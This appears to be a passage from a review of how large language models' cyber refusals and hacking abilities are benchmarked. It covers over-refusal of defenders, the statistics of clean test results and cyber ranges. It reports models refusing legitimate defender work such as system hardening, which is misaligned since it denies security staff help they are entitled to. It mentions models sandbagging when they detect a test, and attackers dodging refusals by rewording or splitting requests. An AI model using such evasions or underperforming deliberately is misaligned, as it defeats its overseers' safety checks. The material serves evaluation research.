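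A written request also rarely shows whether the person is authorised to make it. Mazeika and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by leaving out dual-use requests, such as one for code that encrypts files. This makes the remaining requests easier to label, but it also removes many of the cases a security team would most want to know about.

Models often rely on what users say about themselves when deciding whether to refuse a request. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) compares two requests for the same actions, which included searching a company's cloud storage for passwords and deleting the activity logs. Only the introductions differed, but three leading models refused one request and carried out the other, so an attacker can avoid a refusal by changing the introduction.

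Linder and colleagues, most of them at the AI security company Irregular, propose judging the technical content of a request instead. They illustrate this with a series of requests about a private codebase:

- A search for syntax errors contributes almost nothing to an attack.
- A search for common security flaws contributes a little.
- Writing exploits for the flaws does the main technical work of an attack.
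- Finding vulnerable targets on the internet and running the exploits against them completes nearly all of it.

The framework also considers the possible harm, the expertise required, the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users make such requests. This gives test designers a better basis for grading requests than a harmful-or-harmless label. But the grades are expert judgements, and they don't stop an attacker from splitting a harmful job into smaller requests.

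### What cyber-specific tests add

Meta's CyberSecEval series covers cyber requests in far more depth. The version described in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023) has 1,000 requests for help with attacks, 100 in each of ten categories. The categories come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques real attackers use. They include gaining higher privileges, moving between machines and smuggling data out.

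The model under test answers each request three times. A program first checks each answer for a refusal. If it finds none, one model explains what the answer would mean for an attack, and another decides whether the answer and explanation are malicious. The score is the share of all answers that the second model judges malicious. This method is better than a phrase search, but the judges still read the code without running it. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of thirteen sets of malicious-code requests, also notes that Meta did not report how closely human raters agreed.

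Scoring each category separately can show differences that an overall score would hide. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reports that Meta's Llama 3 models tended to refuse requests for help gaining higher privileges but complied more often with requests to scout a network. Scouting is less dangerous in itself, and network administrators do it too, so complying with those requests more often isn't necessarily a fault.

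Other tests give an agent a harmful, multi-step task and the tools to do it. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes one called AgentHarm, which measures both whether an agent refuses malicious tasks and whether it keeps its useful abilities. An agent that attempts a malicious task but no longer has the skill to finish it is less dangerous than one that completes it, and a count of refusals would not show this difference. Anthropic has also tested malicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent, separately from harmful requests in conversation.

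Red-team tests of agents often use imitation tools, so a harmful action has no real effect. An agent's actions in these tests are closer to an attack than a written answer is, but they are mainly evidence of what the agent will attempt.

### The defenders who get refused

A benchmark that contains only harmful requests gives a perfect score to a model that refuses everything. Suppose evaluators collect 100 requests from criminals and 100 from hospital security staff. One model refuses all 200, while another answers eight of the criminals' requests and 95 of the hospital staff's. A benchmark with only the criminals' requests would rank the first model higher, even though it refuses every request from the hospital staff.

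| Model | Criminals' requests answered | Defenders' requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Answers selectively | 8 of 100 | 95 of 100 |

The model that refuses everything is better if we compare only attack success rates. The selective model may still be safe enough, but that depends on what its eight answers contain, because eight vague phishing emails matter much less than eight working exploits.

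Meta's next version, *CyberSecEval 2* (2024), added a measure of this problem. It gives a model borderline security requests, which may look malicious but are harmless, and reports the share that the model refuses. Several models refused fewer than 15%, while CodeLlama 70B refused 70%. These models are old now, but using the two measures together is still valuable because a developer can't improve both scores by making the model refuse more.

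In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 single-question conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computers from professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the defenders' requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

The models refused some of the most important tasks most often, including 43.8% of requests about hardening (making a system's settings more secure) and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. They refused none about analysing logs. They also refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. The words themselves may not be the cause, since people use them more often when they ask for something risky. Campbell and colleagues could predict refusals much better from the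 overall meaning of a request than from attack words and claims of authorisation, which suggests that the models were reacting to a general resemblance to harmful requests.

The models refused 21.8% of requests from students who mentioned that they were authorised or on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of other requests. When the researchers removed these statements from the refused requests, the group's refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Part of that fall may be chance, because a model that refuses a request once will sometimes answer it on a second attempt. Still, a model trained on many examples of attackers posing as security researchers might reasonably have learned to treat such claims as a sign of misuse.

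The true refusal rates were probably lower than these figures. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases, and also counted vague, unhelpful answers as refusals. In a check of 200 answers, their program labelled 50% as refusals, while human readers labelled 35%. Some refusals were also not clearly mistakes. One student asked for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, and an attacker could use the same tool unchanged.

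Tests of agents can give a very different result. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 runs in which four models received an attack task described as authorised penetration testing (a simulated attack that the system's owner has agreed to). No model kept refusing after the test software repeated that the work was authorised. The researchers withdrew an earlier draft's finding that one model frequently refused, after discovering that they had counted server failures as refusals. The different models and tasks may explain the contrast with the students' experience. Together, the two studies suggest that a claim of authorisation is a poor way to tell defenders from attackers, since models can refuse defenders who make the claim and help attackers who make it.

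Campbell and colleagues published in 2026 but tested models from 2024, so current refusal rates may be quite different. Refusal rates may also vary between products from the same company. Anthropic, for example, gave Claude Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 because Sonnet 5 is much less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5. A security team therefore needs figures for the model and safeguards it will use.

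### Why developers keep using fixed benchmarks

Once researchers have written the requests and checked the judge, a developer can run a fixed benchmark automatically on every new version of a model. This costs far less than building a simulated network or hiring experts to attack each version, and another team can repeat the test. Zhang and colleagues, whose system invents new attacks, still consider fixed sets valuable for tracking known risks. Their system found more failures than replaying the original requests did, and they suggest adding what it finds to the set for future versions.

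A fixed set of requests is probably most useful for catching regressions, which are faults that a new version introduces. Suppose a developer runs the same 200 harmful cyber requests on each version, and the number of harmful answers jumps from six to 31. Both counts may be somewhat wrong, but the requests, the judge and the number of attempts were the same, so the jump is good reason to suspect a fault in the new version. Staff can then read the 31 answers to check whether the judge mislabeled them just because the writing style changed.

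A benchmark works less well when developers train on it. Padmakumar and colleagues warn that developers may tune their models too closely to fixed benchmarks and gain a false sense of security. Mazeika and colleagues tried to prevent this by reserving 410 of HarmBench's 510 requests for final tests and supplying a separate judge for development. But they published the requests, so this works only if developers follow the rules. A company testing its own models can keep a private set of cyber requests and replace some of them regularly.

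## How much does a test without failures prove?

Suppose a developer sends a model 520 harmful cyber requests and the model refuses every one. The model may still sometimes help attackers, because a model that gives a harmful answer to one in every thousand requests would pass this test more often than not. But a short calculation from the test result gives an upper limit on how often the model is likely to give harmful answers.

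### From a clean result to an upper bound

Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to one request, so that it responds safely with probability $1-p$. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances in the next, we can multiply these probabilities. The chance of two safe responses is $(1-p)^2$, and the chance of $n$ safe responses is

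$$P(\text{no harmful answers}) = (1-p)^n$$

A test of 520 requests would almost certainly expose a model that gives harmful answers to 1% of requests, because such a model has only a 0.5% chance of getting through without one. The chance of getting through rises to 59% for a model with a rate of 0.1%, and to 95% for a model with a rate of 0.01%.

To get an upper bound, we look for the rate at which a clean result would happen just 5% of the time. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives

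$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 520 requests this is 0.57%, or about one in 174. Statisticians call it a 95% upper bound, because any model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. (It doesn't mean that there is a 95% probability that the true rate is lower. That would also depend on what we knew about the model before the test.)

The rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand described for doctors in 1983, puts the bound at roughly $3/n$. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small $p$, the logarithm of $1-p$ is about $-p$. For 520 requests the rule gives 0.58%, very close to the exact figure.

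A bound of 0.57% may still be too high for a popular product. If attackers sent 100,000 similar requests, a model that failed at that rate would give about 570 harmful answers.

Cyber ranges take much longer to run, so evaluators usually have far fewer trials. If a model fails to take over a simulated network in ten attempts, the upper bound on its success rate is $1-0.05^{1/10}$, or about 26%. The rule of three, which is a poor approximation for so few trials, gives 30%. A model with a 20% success rate would still fail all ten attempts about 11% of the time.

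The same calculation gives a lower bound when every attempt succeeds. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cyber safeguards off, solved a range called Zero Energy in all 12 runs. Setting $p^{12}=0.05$ gives 78%, so its true success rate on that range could be below 100% but is unlikely to be below 78%.

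### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one view of a model over another, which an upper bound doesn't show. It is the probability of the result if the model is unsafe divided by the probability of the same result if the model is safe. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares a less safe model, with harmful-answer rate $p_u$, and a safer one with half that rate, $p_s$. For a clean result on $n$ prompts the likelihood ratio is

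$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

A model that fails on 0.1% of prompts is 0.77 times as likely to get through 520 prompts without a failure as a model that fails on 0.05%. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should therefore lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 44% after such a result. If the rates were 1% and 0.5%, the same result would lower it to about 7%.

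Kaur measures evidence in bits, where each bit doubles or halves the odds. The table shows two possible results of a 520-prompt test, how much evidence each provides, and which model each favours.

| Rate in the less safe model | No harmful answers | One harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.78 bits for the safer model | 2.77 bits for the safer model |
| 0.1% | 0.38 bits for the safer model | 0.63 bits for the less safe model |
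| 0.01% | 0.04 bits for the safer model | 0.96 bits for the less safe model |

For a test of this size, one harmful answer provides more evidence than a clean result when the less safe model's rate of harmful answers is below about 0.13%. At a rate of 0.01%, it provides about 25 times as much. A clean result then provides almost no evidence, because both models would nearly always produce one, while a harmful answer is still about twice as likely to come from the less safe model.

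In the top row, a single harmful answer counts in the model's favour. At a rate of 1%, the less safe model would give about five harmful answers in 520 and the safer model between two and three, so a single one suggests the safer model. The same is true whenever the less safe model's rate is above about 0.27%. Kaur describes a clean result as stronger evidence than one failure at these rates, where both results favour the safer model. The calculation ignores severity, so a single working exploit could still justify delaying a release.

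Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the most that one result can shift the odds for a fixed testing budget. The most reassurance a developer can get from a fixed benchmark comes from a clean result, which gives 0.38 bits for 520 prompts and a rate of 0.1%. Combining or relabelling the same results can't raise this ceiling, but it can be raised by adding prompts or by using a judge that recognises more of the harmful answers, which increases the rate the test can detect. Even with 100,000 prompts, which Kaur takes as a practical maximum, a clean result wouldn't halve the odds if the less safe model's rate were below about 0.0014%.

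The evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator initially considers the two possibilities equally likely and thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator should ask for enough prompts without a failure to shift the odds by a factor of 100. That means 915 prompts if the less safe model's failure rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

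Kaur had to assume these rates because developers have published few estimates, so the table doesn't show which row applies to a particular model. A few hundred prompts can provide a lot of evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones, and this general pattern is more certain than any single row.

Developers need even more prompts to show that a new version is safer than the last, because both versions' failure rates are uncertain. Kaur estimates that each version needs about 3,679 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%. A developer with 520 prompts could therefore show that the new version's rate is probably below 0.57%, but not that it is lower than the last version's.

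### When the testers adapt

Human red-teamers choose each prompt based on earlier answers, so their prompts aren't independent trials. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial. For a second trial, another tester, or an automated attacker with a new random starting point, would have to start with nothing carried over from the first.

The upper bound depends heavily on what counts as a trial. If an expert sends 100 prompts, each building on the last, and gets no harmful answer, counting each prompt as a trial gives an upper bound of about 3%. But because the prompts build on each other, the whole campaign is one trial, and the upper bound on the campaign success rate is 95%.

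A single campaign can still be strong evidence if it would probably have succeeded against an unsafe model and failed against a safe one. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and $q_0$ the probability that it succeeds against a safe one. A failed campaign then provides

$$\kappa = \left|\log_2\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right| \text{ bits}$$

Suppose the campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. It then fails nine times as often against safe models (90%) as against unsafe ones (10%), so a failed campaign provides $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits of evidence that the model is safe. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence at a rate of 0.1%. Two independent failed campaigns would multiply the odds that the model is safe by 81.

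Suppose another team is so skilled that it succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is safe rise by a factor of only 1.5, or 0.58 bits. Even five independent failures give 2.92 bits, less than one failure by the first team. Both teams have the same attack success rate against unsafe models, so that rate alone can't show how much evidence a failed campaign provides. Kaur chose these percentages to illustrate the formula, and they don't come from real red teams.

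### Why testers need a model that can succeed

To estimate $q_1$, evaluators have to run their procedure on a model they already know has the ability or fault in question. This is a positive control, like the known virus sample a laboratory uses to check that its test can detect the virus. If a broken server makes the last step of a cyber range impossible, every model will fail, and without a positive control the evaluators may conclude that all the models are harmless. Kaur says that AI laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their tests succeed against them.

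Results from the Zero Energy range show how a control helps to interpret failures. The British government's AI Security Institute reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models solved the range in every run that finished, whereas an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it. The Astra results show that the range can be solved, so a fault that made it impossible can't explain Sol's failures. A model with a success rate of at least 78%, the lower bound for GPT-6.2 Astra, would fail twice in a row less than 5% of the time. Even a few failures are therefore good evidence that Sol was less able than GPT-6.2 Astra on this range.

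They are weaker evidence that Sol couldn't solve the range at all. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes the institute's caution that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

A control can also make a test seem more sensitive than it is. If the model under test detects that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms, but the reference model doesn't, the $q_1$ estimated from the reference model will be too high for the model under test. Estimating $q_0$ is even harder, because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptably safe.

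### Trials that resemble each other

Benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template. A model that refuses "Write a keylogger for Windows" will probably also refuse "Write a keylogger for a Mac", so the second refusal adds little information. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\text{DEFF}}$$

Here $m$ is the average number of prompts in a group of similar ones, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is $1+24\times0.1=3.4$. A benchmark of 520 prompts then provides about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. This calculation is a quick approximation. For published results, Kaur recommends a statistical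 model that represents the correlation directly.

Range attempts can be even more closely related. A harness fault that makes an agent lose its notes after an hour may ruin all ten attempts in the same way. With $m=10$ and $\rho=1$, the design effect is 10, so the ten failures count as one. Attempts can also affect each other directly, for example if one leaves behind a file that another can read.

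Evaluators should therefore say what they counted as a trial. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on AI evaluation methods, does this when reporting its evaluator's false alarms. The evaluator raised none in 20 independent components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false alarm rate, below the 20% limit the researchers had set in advance. Splitting the components by test condition gives 54 cases and a bound of 5.4%, but the paper uses this lower figure only descriptively and bases its verdict on the 20 components.

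Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 was harder to interpret, as Kaur explains. It reported harmful answers to four of 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Each of the four prompts could have produced between one and five harmful answers, so the share of harmful answers could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%. Readers couldn't calculate the exact share from the card, although it is the rate that matters to users, who receive individual answers.

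### Test prompts and real requests

So far we have assumed that real requests resemble the test prompts. If they don't, even a million trials without a failure might not put an upper bound on the rate of harmful answers in real use. For example, a model might refuse every request for malware in English but answer the same requests in another language, and an English benchmark would never reveal the problem.

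Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Kaur measured similarity in two ways, by comparing the words and by using a language model to compare the meanings. By both measures, benchmark prompts were on average more than three times as similar to each other as to user queries (0.18 versus 0.057 for words, and 0.19 versus 0.055 for meanings).

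It is unclear what this gap means for safety, because most people in the collection weren't trying to attack anything, and a benchmark of harmful requests ought to differ from their questions. Kaur acknowledges that the benchmarks might still be close to what real attackers write, and knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this. On other measures, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from ordinary queries. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the benchmarks don't represent everyday use, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how well they represent attackers.

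### Many attempts at a long attack

An attacker who fails can try again. For an attack with several steps, the chance of eventual success depends on what the attacker loses after each failure.

An attack might have four steps, each with a 1% chance of success per attempt, and an agent might get 100 attempts in total across the steps. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, for example because the defenders reset the network, its chance of finishing is less than one in a million. If the agent keeps its gains, such as a stolen password, it needs only four successes anywhere in the 100 attempts, and its chance of finishing is about 1.8%.

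*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to an older test of two Gemini 1.0 models. The evaluators had divided a task into four stages and started each model ten times at the beginning of each stage. Each model failed all 40 runs. From these failures, the paper calculates how many attempts a model could make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If each failure erased all progress, the answer was at least 169 attempts. If the model kept its progress, it was only ten.

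Both figures depend on assumptions that the test didn't check. The states the evaluators prepared must be at least as favourable to the model as those it would reach by itself, there must be no other route to the goal, and the model must not get better as it goes along.

A hidden common cause would also make the calculation wrong. Suppose 10% of companies have left an old server unpatched, and both steps of an attack always succeed at those companies and never anywhere else. Each step then has a 10% chance of success at a randomly chosen company. Multiplying the two gives 1% for the whole attack, but the attack's real chance of success is 10%.

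### Proving ability and proving inability

Showing that a model can do something usually takes far fewer trials than showing that it can't. A model that solves a range 30% of the time has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. One success establishes the ability, provided the evaluators have checked that the model didn't find a leaked answer or exploit a grading error. They would need 299 failures in a row to show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%.

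They might be able to afford this. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for solving Zero Energy was $168, so 299 runs at that price would cost about $50,000. But the bound would apply only to that range with the same harness, prompts and time limit, so it wouldn't show what the model would do with better tools.

Evaluators use tools, prompts and computing budget to bring out a model's full ability, a process called elicitation. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that there is no clear point at which they have done enough, because further improvement is always possible. It warns that a technique discovered after release may show that the model needed stronger safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly says that a red team that finds no risks has not shown that the risks are low, particularly if it had limited access or resources.

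A negative result can quickly go out of date. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model couldn't complete Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial control systems. The institute cautioned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. The institute's later *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

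The newer version was probably better, since it also solved another of the institute's ranges six times in ten, up from three. But luck may have played a part. If the earlier version also had ten attempts at Cooling Tower and the two were equally capable, all three successes would come from the newer version about 11% of the time.

Using likelihood ratios to weigh evidence of inability still requires judgement. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an attempt to apply them to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind had argued that a model lacked the ability to scheme, or secretly pursue goals of its own. Two of the reviewers found this way of weighing the evidence useful, but the review team published no exact ratios because the probabilities were highly subjective and the pieces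 of evidence overlapped. The main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right ability and whether the results would hold after release.

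## How are hacking abilities measured, from single puzzles to simulated networks?

Tests of hacking ability range from short puzzles to simulated company networks that would take an expert about 20 hours to break into. The shorter tests usually give the agent a lot of help, such as a description of the flaw it has to exploit. The longer ones give it less help and make it link many steps together, so they are closer to a real attack but much more expensive to build and run. By December 2026, many of the shorter tests had become too easy for the best models, which had also solved the hardest network the British government had built for such tests.

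### Competition puzzles

*Cybench* (2024) is a collection of 40 CTF tasks from hacking competitions. The agent gets a task description, any accompanying files, and a machine on which it can run commands. It has to find and submit a hidden piece of text, which a simple program can check. *Cybench* uses the time the first human team took to solve each task as a guide to difficulty, and splits tasks into subtasks to show how far an agent got before it failed. As in other CTF tasks, a solution always exists, and nobody is trying to stop the agent from finding it.

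Cybench probably doesn't separate today's best models, because they do very well on newer tasks of the same kind. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a suite of about 95 such tasks. The easiest need some technical background but little security knowledge, and the hardest would typically need someone with at least ten years' experience. According to AISI, no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a year later GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of them and Mythos Preview 68.6%, while GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 passed about half. AISI had earlier reported a 73% pass rate for Mythos Preview, so a gap of two or three points between models means little.

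Scores have risen further since then. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on single tasks. Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85%. Because Astra already has the maximum score on these tasks, they can't show whether a later model is better. Tasks on evading detection can still measure improvement, since Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%.

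### Real flaws in real software

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 real software projects, rather than on puzzles with deliberately planted flaws. The agent gets the source code and a short description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. The best combinations of model and harness succeeded about 20% of the time. The work also uncovered 34 zero-days and 18 earlier patches that hadn't fully fixed the flaw, so the findings were also useful to defenders.

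Researchers measured that 20% before the large gains of 2026, so it doesn't show how well current models perform. CyberGym left much more room for improvement than a set of 40 puzzles, so it could distinguish between models for longer. But it mainly measures how well they can trigger a flaw that somebody has already described. The agent doesn't have to find the flaw or do anything useful with it, and a thief gains very little from an input that only crashes a program.

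*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) examines the gap between causing a crash and building a working attack. It uses 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, which was chosen because it is widely used and unusually well protected. For each flaw, the agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw, and the patch that fixed it. The agent can earn credit for 16 separate abilities, grouped into five levels.

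| Level, from easiest to hardest | What the agent has to show |
|---|---|
| Reaching the flaw | Its input runs the faulty lines of code |
| Triggering the flaw | Its input makes the vulnerable version misbehave but not the repaired one |
| Limited control | It can read or change memory inside V8's own protective barrier |
| Wider control | It can read or change memory outside that barrier |
| Takeover | It can redirect the program and finally run code of its own |

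Programs do all the grading. For example, to check that an agent can read memory, the grading program hides a random number there, and the agent's code must retrieve it. The number changes each time, so the agent can't pass by copying an old answer or just claiming success.

Lee and Brumley gave each agent 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. They preferred this to a time limit, which would penalise a model whose provider was slow that day. In ExploitGym, a similar benchmark, a two-hour limit had allowed some models about eight times as many turns as others.

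In May 2026, none of the eight publicly available models ran its own code in the main test. GPT-5.5 came closest, on one flaw, and succeeded on it when the researchers replaced their standard harness with the developer's own tool. Mythos Preview, which was not public, succeeded on 18 of the 41 flaws with the standard harness. The public models could often make V8 crash, so a benchmark that only checked for crashes would have missed most of this difference.

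The benchmark lasted only a few months as a test of the strongest models. By September, OpenAI had reported a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra, up from 78.5% for its previous model, according to the blogger Alex Goryachev. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39.0% on OpenAI's second set, which uses more recent flaws, and 42.4% on ExploitGym. These scores are low enough that both tests can still show whether later models improve on Astra. Contamination may partly explain the drop from 100% to 39.0%, but the newer flaws may also be harder.

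### From one flaw to a whole intrusion

An agent that can exploit any flaw it is pointed at may still be bad at attacking a whole network. After breaking into one machine, it has to work out what else is on the network, where the passwords it has found will work, and what to do when a step fails. This is partly why AISI moved from competition puzzles to its own cyber ranges. Ghanem (2025) writes in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the puzzles are too simple and unrealistic for testing advanced models, and that they poorly represent the monitoring defenders use.

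Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* tests this kind of planning at three levels. The lowest tests one skill, the middle tests a sequence of steps, and the highest simulates a full attack with several routes. To write a scenario, the designers study a real incident and note what the attackers decided and what limited them. They turn these notes into an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes that also lists what an attacker needs before each step. Then they build a new network where the agent can follow any of the routes.

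Some scenarios include simulated employees, who differ in how easily they can be fooled, and monitoring tools that react to what the agent does. Evaluators record whether an agent fails and how. For example, it might choose a route that leads nowhere or forget which machines it has already broken into. These records could help show whether a model can guide a beginner through an attack, since a beginner wouldn't know how to help the model recover from such failures.

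Irregular keeps the scenarios private to keep them out of training data, which also prevents outside researchers from repeating the tests. It acknowledges that simulated staff and defences can't fully reproduce real ones, and that the benchmark measures the build-up of small errors only roughly and doesn't yet fully cover teams of agents working together.

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), by contrast, published the networks in their benchmark, *AGENTCYBERRANGE*. One part of the benchmark has 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications, which the agent has to find and exploit from outside. The other has eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines, where the agent starts with a way in and has to spread. Some of these networks have antivirus-style defences or honeypots, which are decoy machines for catching intruders.

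At the lowest level of help, the agent gets only the address of a web application or of a network's entry point. At higher levels, the researchers tell it which pages are vulnerable and what kind of flaw each has, or give it a map of the network and a list of known flaws. GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex tool performed best of the six systems.

| Task | With little information | With more specific hints |
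|---|---|---|
| Breaking into web applications | 16.1% | 33.0% |
| Spreading through a network | 31.7% | 46.3% |

The hints doubled the success rate on web applications, so finding the flaw is a large part of the difficulty there. CyberGym and ExploitBench largely leave out this step. Even with hints, the agent failed on two thirds of the web tasks. The agents also overlooked hidden pages, set off honeypots and got quite different results when they repeated a task.

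The success rates also understate what the agents achieved, because they leave out real flaws the agents found that weren't part of the benchmark. These included a zero-day in ComfyUI, a popular program for making images with AI. The tests also came before GPT-6 Astra, so the low percentages shouldn't reassure anyone about the strongest models now.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI has tested a series of models on the same two ranges, so progress can be tracked over time. One of them, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and has to copy sensitive data out of a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps, such as surveying the network, stealing passwords and moving from one machine to the next. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses the results,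 describes the harness as fairly standard, with a common set of security tools and a way to condense the agent's notes when they grow too long.

The second range, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs machinery in a factory or power plant. The designers planted an attack route in each range, and neither range has staff who respond or any penalty for setting off an alarm.

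*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's study of the two ranges, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per attempt, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, the newest. The token budget and the range stayed the same, so the increase is good evidence that the models themselves improved.

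No model finished the 32-step attack. The best single attempt completed 22 steps (69%), which AISI estimated would take a human expert about six of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack (43%). (AISI later raised the 14-hour estimate to about 20 hours.) The later steps therefore take longer on average, so a step count can make an agent look closer to finishing than it is. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of the seven steps, and none got past the third.

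### What more tokens buy

The same study found that agents got further when they had more tokens to spend, and that the gains followed a simple pattern. If $T$ is the number of tokens and $s$ the average number of steps completed, then roughly

$$s(T) = a + b\log_{10} T$$

where $a$ and $b$ are numbers that differ between models. Each tenfold increase in tokens adds about $b$ steps, however many tokens the agent already had. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. A model that averaged 10 steps with the smaller budget and gained the full 59% would average 15.9 with the larger one. If the pattern continued, a billion tokens would take it to 21.8.

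These gains can't continue forever, since the range has only 32 steps, but AISI saw no sign of them levelling off by 100 million tokens. An attacker needs only more money, not more skill, to get them. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. If evaluators stop at 10 million tokens to save money, they may report that a model can't do something that a criminal could get it to do for less than $100.

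### The first full solves

In April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6 came out, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. GPT-5.5 was the second, finishing in two of ten attempts in AISI's first report on it and three of ten in a later one. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and was also the first model to solve Cooling Tower. By July, four publicly released models had finished The Last Ones, one of them in seven of ten attempts. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result around that time, ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

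AISI also tracks progress on its single tasks, using a measure called the time horizon. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, and then works out the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the answer was 16 minutes. If the horizon of the best models doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it has grown from $h_0$ to

$$h(t) = h_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$$

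In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time $d$ at eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Over a year, the horizon would grow 2.8-fold at the earlier rate and 5.9-fold at the revised one. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has found a similar rate for software work in general, with a doubling time of about 4.2 months by AISI's calculation.

The faster trend depends little on any single model, since the AI Security Institute's estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever one it left out. The human times are less certain because the institute timed real experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

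Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted, and the suite could no longer measure them properly. It has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. AISI limited both models to 2.5 million tokens per task, a deliberately low limit that keeps results comparable. Without it, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. It isn't clear whether the two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend, and longer tasks would be needed to find out.

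### Zero Energy

AISI built Zero Energy, a simulation of the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, to be much harder than The Last Ones. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's designers considered likely threats in advance and put the design through a security review. Constantin adds that AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

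The designers also planted no weakness in Zero Energy, so the agent had to discover one that they and the reviewers had missed. In The Last Ones, by contrast, an agent can succeed by trying standard techniques until it finds the weakness planted for it.

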